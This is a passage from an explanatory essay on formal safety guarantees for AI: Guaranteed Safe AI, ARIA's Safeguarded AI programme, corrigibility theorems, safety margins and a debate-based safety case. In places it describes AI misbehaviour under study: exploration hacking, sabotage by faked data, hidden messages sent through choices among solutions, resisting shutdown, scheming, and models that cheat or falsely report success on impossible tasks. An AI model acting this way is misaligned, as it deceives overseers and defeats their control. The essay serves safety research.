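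The storeroom model covers many possible rooms because it gives ranges instead of exact rates. The company can widen it further by adding every world in which the thermometer sticks, at any time and at any reading.

The verifier can then no longer rely on new readings, so it has to track the range of temperatures the room might have. After one trusted reading, that range is 1 °C wide. It widens by 0.2 °C each minute, whichever setting the AI chooses. After 45 minutes it is 10 °C wide and fills the whole permitted band, so no setting is provably safe. The company could still use the AI for a little under 45 minutes at a time, with a technician checking the thermometer before each new period.

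Adding two more thermometers removes the time limit. If at most one of the three is faulty, the middle reading is always within 0.5 °C of the true temperature, and the original proof works again with that reading. The proof now covers anything one faulty thermometer might do, even if somebody has tampered with it. The remaining failure story is that two thermometers fail together, for example in a power surge.

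Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way. The model lists everything a worker might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and the verifier has to prove safety for each possibility. A longer list gives a stronger guarantee but forces the AI to be more cautious, just as Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents give up opportunities by planning for the worst.

Some doubt about the model always remains, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include it in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε on each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a minute, this lower bound is 99.9% for a day and 59% for a year.

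They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | In the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | An AI trained on old heating records |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A network that predicts the next temperature |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people test against known science | A learned model that people compare with the textbook account of heat loss |
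| 3 | Causal models that experts have checked in full | The three lines above, after a heating engineer has checked them |
| 4 | Models proved to follow from the laws of physics | Heating and cooling rates derived from the walls and the heater |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | "The controller sends only 'on' or 'off'" |

A similar scale for specifications runs from none to a complete description of everything people want. A temperature limit is near the middle, because someone can write it by hand. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to write down, because whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. An easily measured substitute may stop matching real harm once a capable AI optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that an AI can satisfy a specification completely, so that it has no reason to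 keep optimising.

### Mars landers and viruses

Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are out of reach in the near term. He says that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world isn't one. His example is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land. By one analysis, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission. Dickson knows of no engineered system with a formal guarantee about its behaviour in the physical world, and he thinks engineers' predictions of such behaviour are estimates.

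Models of living things are further away still. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, Dickson says, someone would have to simulate a virus's effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Nobody can measure a body's starting state in enough detail for such a simulation, either.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. "The temperature will stay below 50" is useful even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. To rule out an infection, she would check each protein the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a body. Ammann concedes that the test is too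 hard for current science.

In principle, her reply answers Dickson's point about simulation. But he also mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a human cell, which a proof that no virus can enter a cell doesn't cover. The method can handle one route to harm at a time, and people still have to identify each route.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the worry that the world is too complex to model. They answer that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a verifier needs a model that covers every plan, which is more than an attacker needs to find one that works. People also might not be able to read the AI's model, as in Christiano's stories about inaccessible information. Their stronger answer is that every method of making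 AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that with a world model those beliefs are at least written down.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the proposal but did not co-author it. He argues that the proposal moves the hard problem into the world model without solving it. He thinks people who understand a danger well enough to model it formally have already done most of the work, and would spend their time better listing the threats and dealing with them directly.

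He also objects that supporters use closed, well-understood systems to argue that the method is feasible, then switch to general-purpose AI to argue that it is necessary. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and wants to see a working demonstration.

Ammann accepts much of the first half of this complaint. She doesn't expect the method to produce safe chatbots, because language is too open-ended. She recommends it instead for areas such as power grids and supply chains. She hopes that many narrow applications will add up to something broad, and that secure infrastructure will limit what a dangerous AI can do elsewhere.

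They also disagree about monitoring. Ammann wants a monitor to compare the real system with the model and hand control to a simpler backup when the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That is too strong, because a monitor can check the assumptions behind a proof. The storeroom proof assumes that at most one thermometer is faulty, and a monitor can check this by detecting when all three disagree.

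### People as part of the model

Ammann says the method is meant for AIs that may be too dangerous to talk to, because they could understand and exploit human psychology. One commenter, who had studied program synthesis, asked how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough for a proof, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it.

Listing everything a person might do doesn't solve this. If a persuasive AI can talk a worker into anything, the list includes carrying a second heater into the storeroom, and then no plan passes.

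Ammann's answer is to restrict what the AI can communicate. Suppose the verifier accepts a solution only with proofs that it is correct and that no other solution is. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 heating schedules were equally good, the AI could send ten bits through its choice among them, and over many days these could add up to a long hidden message.

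The commenter had foreseen this answer and asked what share of economically valuable work consists of problems with one provably correct solution. Ammann suggests that designers could relax the rule and limit the amount of information instead. This would allow more kinds of work but also give the AI a channel to the people it might manipulate.

### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. It began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and will end in late 2027. He planned to use advanced AI behind a verified "gatekeeper" in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in that way.

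Most of that plan has changed. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he cancelled an £18 million grant for specialised machine learning because several new models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and he thought the abilities he wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA then dropped its next round of physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the main page for the programme, progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use the same AI without it.

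Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million now pays for software that helps people and AI agents write models and proofs together, and the first applications are in cybersecurity.

It is easier to prove things about software than about a storeroom because software's behaviour is already close to mathematics. The obstacle has been the labour required. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, estimates that the proofs for the seL4 kernel took 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI can now do much of the search for proofs, and nobody has to trust the AI because a small program can check the finished proof.

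ARIA's call combines proofs with failure stories. Three to six teams spend six weeks at a time building and verifying a piece of software. A separate team then spends a week trying to break it, and the builders spend another week learning from the results. ARIA includes the attacks because the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real one, and an assumption may fail in use. The proofs will not cover attacks outside the model, such as tricking an employee.

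By late 2026, the results were mostly foundations. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many projects on the mathematics of world models, several of them finished, including one led by Kosoy. Together, the projects are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AIs will write models and proofs. In Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a participant at a meeting of 60 researchers calls the plan to integrate the teams' many formalisms "a huge job".

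A project on medicine supply chains is closer to practice. ARIA reports that the project's team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their work and identified promising uses, and is now developing products with industrial partners. The funded cybersecurity work was due to start in September 2026, but in November ARIA had not yet announced the first-round winners, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding notice. None of this work has yet provided the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for.

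### Why no procedure can verify every program

Even with a perfect world model and a perfect specification, a verifier faces a limit that computer scientists have known since the 1930s. A short argument shows it for the cleaning robot:

1. Suppose someone has a checker that reads any robot's program and always says correctly whether the robot will ever disable its off switch.
2. Take any other program P. Write a robot program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, disables the switch.
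3. This robot disables its switch exactly when P finishes, so the checker's answer reveals whether P ever finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can work this out for every program, so the checker can't exist.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies an argument of this kind to agents that an attacker may have modified. It shows that no general method can decide whether such an agent will ever stop accepting correction.

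The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. Engineers need an answer for only one program, and they can write it to be easy to check, as seL4's developers did with their kernel. A verifier can also reject any program it fails to prove safe, although it will then reject some safe programs. The storeroom verifier avoids the difficulty by checking each setting instead of the AI's program.

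Safety is also easier to certify over a limited time. Nayebi shows that an efficient randomized procedure can certify safety over a fixed number of steps. A company could convince a regulator of the result without revealing how its agent works. But a certificate for 1,000 steps doesn't rule out an agent that waits until step 1,001 to cause harm.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Verification assumes that somebody has already decided what the AI should do. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how much communication that decision takes. This paper and the one on corrigibility are both from the 2026 conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers.

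A person and a robot each have beliefs about which of D situations they are in, and they want to evaluate M objectives. They take turns sending messages and revising their estimates. They count as aligned when, for every objective, their estimates differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. For N people and robots, the number of messages they need is at most a constant times

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²).

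For one person, one robot and one objective, this becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are both 0.1 and the constant is 1, the second term is 10,000. D can be much larger, because a storeroom described by 40 yes/no facts has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible situations. If the person and the robot had started with the same beliefs, an earlier result by Scott Aaronson would let them agree after about 1,000 messages, regardless of the number of situations. Nearly all the messages therefore come from dropping the assumption of shared starting beliefs, which Nayebi considers unrealistic even for two people.

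These figures are upper limits, so a cleverer exchange might need less communication, but Nayebi's lower bound limits how much less. When the number of objectives or agents is exponentially large, any exchange of messages requires a correspondingly large amount of communication. For example, if a person has M unrelated yes/no preferences, the robot has to receive at least M bits to learn them all, since an answer about one gives no information about the others.

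The bounds also assume, in the robot's favor, that everyone is perfectly rational, has unlimited computing power, wants to cooperate and knows what kinds of information the others started with. Limited computing power and noisy messages make the resources required grow exponentially with the number of situations, objectives and agents.

The lower bound is a reason not to try to settle everything, but it matters less when preferences are related. Someone who says "never damage the wiring" has answered thousands of questions about products and rooms at once. The framework also measures only whether estimates agree, so a robot could agree with its owner about everything and still act differently.

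### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi concludes that designers should settle on a small set of values, and proposes five that would make an AI corrigible. A corrigible AI shuts down when asked, doesn't otherwise try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, passes these habits on to any AI it builds, and otherwise does its job. According to another of Nayebi's theorems, an agent that simply maximises one reward can't meet all these conditions in every environment. The theorem covers environments where the agent can tamper with its own reward and is rewarded for some outcomes that people consider catastrophic.

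The corrigibility theorem concerns a game with one round. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. It receives five scores:

| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching off | 10 |
| Access to the off switch | 0 if the switch works as well as before, down to −1 | 7 |
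| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if the robot's options are unchanged, down to −1 | 5 |
| The task | Between −1 and +1 | 1 |

The robot maximises the weighted total. The weights have to be far enough apart that no gain on lower objectives can outweigh a loss on a higher one. With the weights above, a robot that acts at once instead of waiting loses 20 points for deference and can gain at most 19 (12 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task). So it waits, however valuable the task is. Nayebi proves that under such weights the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids lasting side effects, and does the task as well as those rules permit.

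A corrigible robot can still be useless or even harmful. If its owner approves everything, a robot that waits for approval can still pour solvent over the wiring. To show that people don't lose on average, Nayebi adds two assumptions. The person must be vigilant, pressing the switch whenever the evidence suggests that stopping is better than continuing. Shutting down at the start must also do no harm on average, which would be false for an AI flying a plane.

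The truthfulness score checks sentences one at a time, so a robot gets a perfect score for true statements that together suggest something false. Barnes and Christiano saw debaters win with this tactic. Only the person's vigilance protects against it here, which makes vigilance a demanding assumption.

Engineers would also have to train networks to compute the five scores, and the networks would make mistakes. For one round, Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure by a constant times

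planning error + 4 × scoring error.

If any side effect lowers the score by at least half a point before weighting, the constant for the example weights is 3.2. With both errors at 0.01, the bound is 16%. Lowering it to 0.1% requires both errors to be about 0.00006, on a total score that spans 46 points. The scoring error is the largest error across all possible situations, so one badly scored situation can make the bound useless.

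Another theorem covers robots that build other robots, over many rounds. It requires only that the scores have a small average squared error. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of collecting data that covers enough situations. But a small average error doesn't rule out the one-in-a-billion failures whose probability ARC is trying to estimate.

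## Comparing the cases and combining stories with proofs

None of the theorems in these cases excludes every failure story. For each case, the table lists the original story, the formal statement, the assumption that matters most, and a leading story that the theorem does not exclude.

| Case | Failure story | Formal statement | Main assumption | Leading surviving story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's search | A plan takes over the cameras and shows a false scene | None | People would think of a plausible failure if there were one | A failure that nobody imagined |
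| Encryption | An eavesdropper learns part of a message | No efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing | A problem in number theory is hard | The attacker alters messages or watches how the receiver reacts |
| Power-seeking | An agent resists shutdown, whatever its goal | Most reward functions favor staying on | Training picks goals roughly as the count does | An agent seeks power because training rewarded it |
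| Irreversible mistakes | A robot learns that an action is fatal by trying it | Regret stays low | One hypothesis is true, and the advisor never enters a trap | A tired advisor slips once, and the robot copies the slip daily |
| Imitation | A hypothesis predicts well for years, then betrays the user | Disasters stay rare if the demonstrator almost never causes them | The true hypothesis has enough starting weight | Several networks share a flaw and agree on a disaster |
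| Debate | A long argument hides one false step | Honest answers win on average | Human judges are right about the last step | Judges share a misconception |
| Rare failures | A trigger is too rare for tests to find | For random networks, an estimate beats sampling | Nobody has missed an important connection | Three safety checks fail for one reason |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | A controller causes physical harm | Every permitted action keeps the system within limits | The world model covers what happens | Two thermometers fail together |

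The theorem in the power-seeking row supports part of the failure story, so if one of its assumptions is false, the case for alarm is weaker. In the other rows with a theorem, a false assumption weakens the case for safety instead.

### Four kinds of gap

Some failure stories survive a proof because the theorem rules out a different harm. Goldwasser and Micali's proof rules out an eavesdropper reading a vote, but not changing it. Holland and colleagues point out that the judge in a debate may reach the right verdict while a debater uses the choice, order and framing of true statements to influence the judge's beliefs about something else. Researchers usually respond with a new definition. Quantilizers, which choose at random among a trusted person's better plans, partly avoid the problem. Abram Demski praises them in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* because their bound requires very few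 assumptions about what a catastrophe is. The bound covers any harm that the trusted person rarely causes.

A mathematical model can also leave out part of the real system, such as the length field in an SSH packet. Researchers can add the missing part once they know about it, but they usually need a good failure story or an actual attack to find it.

In alignment, the system engineers build often differs from the one in the proof. Cohen's imitator uses exact Bayesian weights, whereas a practical version would need neural networks to approximate them. The theorem about prover–estimator debate describes an equilibrium, but small language models trained on a version of that game did not come close to it. A better theorem about the ideal system doesn't make the two more alike, so researchers have to study the system engineers build.

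Finally, a safe method may have such large drawbacks that nobody uses it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call these drawbacks a "safety tax". Their extreme example is a rule that companies may build only AI no more capable than that of 2010. Such AI couldn't cause a catastrophe, but many companies would break the rule because stronger systems are so useful. A method with a flawless proof can go unused for the same reason. In that failure story, a competitor skips the method and trains a dangerous system.

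### Adding up the doubt

A theorem with several doubtful assumptions still limits the probability of harm. Let b be the theorem's own limit, which applies when every assumption is true, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the probabilities that each assumption is false. Then

P(harm) ≤ b + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

Harm can happen in two ways. Either every assumption is true and the system fails anyway, which has probability at most b, or at least one assumption is false, which has probability at most the sum of the doubts.

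Suppose the cleaning company has three thermometers in its heated storeroom and a proof that limits the chance of overheating in a year to 0.1%. The proof rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| Working thermometers are accurate to 0.5 °C | 2% |
| The room warms and cools at the rates in the model | 5% |
| The computer runs the verifier correctly | 1% |
| No two thermometers fail together | 10% |

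The total is 0.1 + 2 + 5 + 1 + 10 = 18.1%. The company could hire a mathematician to make the theorem a hundred times tighter, which would lower the total to 18.001%. Halving the doubt about the thermometers would lower it to 13.1%.

A failure story tells the company how to do that. A critic points out that all three thermometers share a power supply, so one surge could destroy them. An engineer then designs a surge test that would expose a common weakness 80% of the time if there is one, and that never gives a false alarm. If the thermometers pass, the remaining doubt is

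(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%,

and the total falls to 10.3%. One afternoon of testing has achieved far more than any improvement to the theorem could.

The sum is an upper limit, and the real risk may be well below it. The doubts may overlap, since a careless installer could cause several of these problems at once. Also, a false assumption doesn't always lead to harm. If two thermometers fail together but the room overheats in only a quarter of such cases, that row contributes 2.5% instead of 10%. A detailed failure story helps here too, because it describes what else has to go wrong.

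This reasoning departs from Christiano's worst-case standard, because an unlikely story only adds its probability to the total probability of failure instead of ruling out the method. Demski warns against counting that probability too narrowly, because one counterexample often suggests others like it. A power surge might have a probability of only 0.5%, but if there are twenty equally likely ways for the thermometers to fail together, the total is up to 10%.

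The doubts are also guesses, and the list of assumptions may be incomplete. In 2002, for example, nobody analysing SSH would have assigned a probability to trouble with the length field. A careful analyst would therefore add a further doubt for assumptions that nobody has noticed, though its size is hard to judge. The 2009 attack worked against one of the four SSH variants with proofs, but four designs from a single paper are too few to give a reliable rate.

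### Safety margins and shared assumptions

A single argument fails if any of its assumptions is false, so engineers like to have several. Demski suggests measuring this protection by a "safety margin", the number of confidently held assumptions that can fail while a sound argument for safety remains. His example has three assumptions, A, B and C, and three arguments, each of which uses a different pair. If any one assumption is false, the argument from the other two still stands, so the margin is 1, compared with 0 for a plan with only one argument.

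Two arguments can also have a margin of 0. Suppose one uses A and B, and the other uses A and C. Both collapse if A is false. The table shows how much this matters if each assumption has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others:

| Arguments | Safety margin | Chance that every argument fails | Chance if the arguments were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
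| A and B; A and C | 0 | 5.2% | 0.95% |
| A and B; A and C; B and C | 1 | 0.7% | 0.09% |

The second argument cuts the risk by less than half, because no number of arguments that rely on A can bring the risk below 5%. Someone who treats the two arguments as independent will wrongly think that the second cuts the risk by a factor of ten. The three arguments do better, but the chance that they all fail is still nearly eight times what it would be if they were independent.

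Demski adds that people can inflate a safety margin by lowering their standards. A plan may have an impressive margin of 6 even though none of its arguments is convincing.

Dung and Mai applied similar reasoning to alignment techniques. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail together is one in 10 billion if they are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. To see which techniques might fail together, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as AIs colluding or deceiving their trainers early. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels all fit easily into current training, but all three were vulnerable to the same five conditions.

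Debate combined better with representation engineering, which finds and alters a network's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty. The only weakness Dung and Mai clearly assigned to both was that an AI may apply the wrong lesson from its training in new situations. They reached these conclusions by reasoning, without experiments, and describe the analysis as highly uncertain.

Some of the guarantees in the table of cases also share weaknesses. If a company trained an imitator like Cohen's and added Bengio's guardrail as a second layer of protection, both would rely on neural networks to approximate Bayesian weights. If both approximations went wrong in the same way, the guardrail could approve the imitator's mistakes.

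Shared assumptions are harder to spot in a large body of research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical set of ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. Together they look reassuring, but if all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do, they may all be wrong.

Checking the papers in pairs isn't enough. Suppose three tests are each wrong half the time. Even if every pair is statistically independent, all three can be wrong together one time in four instead of one time in eight. This happens if the third test is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong.

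### A safety case built on debate

Engineers in dangerous industries combine proofs, tests and expert judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl and three colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) outlined a safety case for an AI that does research inside an AI company.

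In their scenario, the AI works in an offline data center for about 12 hours and does a week or two of human work. It sends back a research paper, and staff then reset the data center. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking data. Its developers have trained it through debate and keep training it while it works. The argument that it is safe has four main claims:

| Claim | What a proof can show | What tests can show | What rests on judgement or is missing |
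|---|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play almost as well as possible | Good enough debaters exist that need only realistic computing power | Further training brings little improvement | A way to show that the AI isn't holding back good moves |
| Debaters who play this well are rarely wrong | Debate gives nearly the same answers as checking every possible argument | How often human judges make systematic mistakes | Whether checking every argument would find the truth, and whether small doubts would change the result |
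| The error rate stays low in use | A bound on losses, if the training signal is good | Whether retraining works and happens often enough | How to cope with dangers too great to correct by retraining |
| Errors this rare can't cause a disaster | How many bad actions to expect | Whether staff follow the rules | How many bad actions sabotage would take |

The largest gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which an AI avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, Alice may know a better way to argue but never use it. Buhl and her colleagues did not know how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob while Alice stays the same. If her score barely falls, she was probably already playing close to her best. Another is to use ARC's methods for explaining networks to predict why training has stopped improving.

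The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of all its actions are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in one run. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 in a single run is less than one in a million. But an AI that chooses when to make errors could behave perfectly in two runs and take 30 bad actions in the third, while still averaging 1%. The argument therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, not just a low average.

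Buhl and her colleagues add a final check. Before anyone uses the paper, an AI trained as a checker debates the paper's accuracy several times, and staff discard the paper if it fails even once. If each debate catches a false paper 80% of the time, and the debates are independent, a false paper passes all five about 0.03% of the time. But if all five judges share a misconception that the paper relies on, the last four debates may add nothing to the first.

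Buhl and her colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. They left some of the evidence boxes in their diagram blank, including the one for the stability of arguments. The argument also applies only where a few mistakes can't do great damage. The third and fourth claims would fail for a more dangerous AI, because it might cause a catastrophe before anyone could retrain it. In its research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team treats theoretical guarantees as one part of a safety case, alongside tests of a model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings.

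Later work has strengthened parts of the argument. The prover–estimator debate theorem covers average performance and uses a weaker type of equilibrium than earlier debate theorems did. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduces a protocol with a worst-case guarantee for the stronger type, in which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This is relevant to the second claim, but training would still have to produce debaters who play that way.

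On human error, Carro and colleagues found that judges who were highly confident after a debate were more reliable, while those who began with low confidence gained more from it. Developers could use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to review. Kenton and colleagues improved accuracy in mathematics with debate training. They leave two of the harder problems to future work: how to handle tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, and whether debate reduces scheming.

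Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in safety engineering and law, object to how AI researchers write safety cases in general. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write theirs to justify releasing a finished model. They draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe because of many decisions during their design. Throwing birds into an engine is only one of the tests along the way. The debate sketch partly answers this objection because its central evidence concerns how developers train the AI, but it takes the model that enters debate training as given.

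They also want developers to record the risk that remains and name someone who accepts it. British regulators ask companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". This standard helps a company decide whether to keep reducing a doubt, but it is hard to apply when the harm might be human extinction, since even a tiny probability may be unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks, so they would probably put less weight on the proofs in the debate sketch than Buhl and her colleagues do.

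Three of the four people who wrote the sketch later identified another problem in their paper with Bowkis. Debate protocols break a question into parts and combine the answers, which is simple when each part follows logically from the others. But a safety case combines uncertain pieces of evidence that may share a mistake. Existing protocols can't account for this well, so debate can't yet check the last step of the argument it is meant to support. One proposal is to have an AI replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain most of the same information. People would have fewer results to check and fewer connections to trace, but they would need evidence that the AI had kept the right information.

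### Who can check each part

AI systems already do a growing share of AI companies' research, so the next safety case may be largely their work. In 2025 Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, asked which parts of this work people could trust. He sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on a test.
- "Normal science" produces experiments that others can repeat or mathematics that others can check.
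- In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it.

Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be the hardest kind to automate, because people have a poor record of settling conceptual arguments. He includes formalizing concepts and writing safety cases in this category. He therefore wants AIs to do a lot of experimental work first, including tests of how well people can judge research with AI help. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and ask physicists from other fields to recover them using the AI. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them.

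Mathematics in 2026 supports Carlsmith's optimism about formal work. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-written mathematics, about 45% of them with proof code in Lean, which a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such code, notes that OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as remarkably good at proving theorems both in Lean and in ordinary mathematical prose.

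A checked proof establishes the theorem written in the code, which may not be the theorem a reader has in mind. theHigherGeometer (2026), a social media user, quotes Xena's finding that OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

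People still have to check that the code matches the claim. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns readers to verify this match themselves. Xena describes tests that readers should apply to AI-written code and notes that nobody had applied them systematically to OpenAI's release. Avigad and colleagues fear that a rush to formalize all of mathematics could do lasting damage. The committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

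A safety theorem's definitions must also match the real world. A computer check would have caught the error in the first version of the theorem about prover–estimator debate, but it would not have shown whether human judges share a misconception. Kosoy's conditions for deploying her own design require extensive tests of the assumptions as well as a more developed theory.

Bowkis and colleagues make the same distinction between "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, and "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what a result implies about a real AI. They expect people to miss more mistakes in AI-written research than in human research, even if the AI isn't scheming. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. Some will be mistakes that no person would make. An AI could, for example, name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal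 to the model that it is being tested.

They also cite 2026 results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. An AI could respond to an impossible theorem in a similar way. Everitt and colleagues showed that a robot cannot be guaranteed to behave well however its sensor fails. An AI asked to prove that guarantee might define "dirty" as "the sensor reading is high" and return a valid proof.

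In most sciences, people discover a mistake like this when they try out the result. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for UK AISI's alignment team, argues that alignment may offer few tasks where trying out the result is safe. Developers can have a model play chess to see whether a new training method improved its play, but they can't safely give a superintelligent AI the chance to seize power to see whether it would.

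Reviewers could respond by trusting all AI-written research less. This would protect them from false confidence, but it would also discard much of the value of the good work. Checked proofs lessen this problem because a reader has to examine only the assumptions and definitions, which may fit on one page even if the proof is thousands of pages long.

Proofs that are easy to produce can also reduce the doubts about assumptions. In the storeroom, the company could ask an AI to prove the same temperature limit without assuming that two thermometers never fail together. Such a proof would remove the largest number from the sum of those doubts. The company could also ask for several proofs that have no assumption in common, which would raise the safety margin. If the AI failed to find a proof, its search might still turn up a counterexample, which would provide a new failure story.

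Failure stories can test the definitions too. Before trusting a theorem about clean floors, an engineer can translate each known story into the theorem's terms and check whether the harm still counts as harm. With the careless definition of "dirty", a filthy office with a cloth over the sensor counts as clean, so the engineer can reject the theorem without reading its proof.
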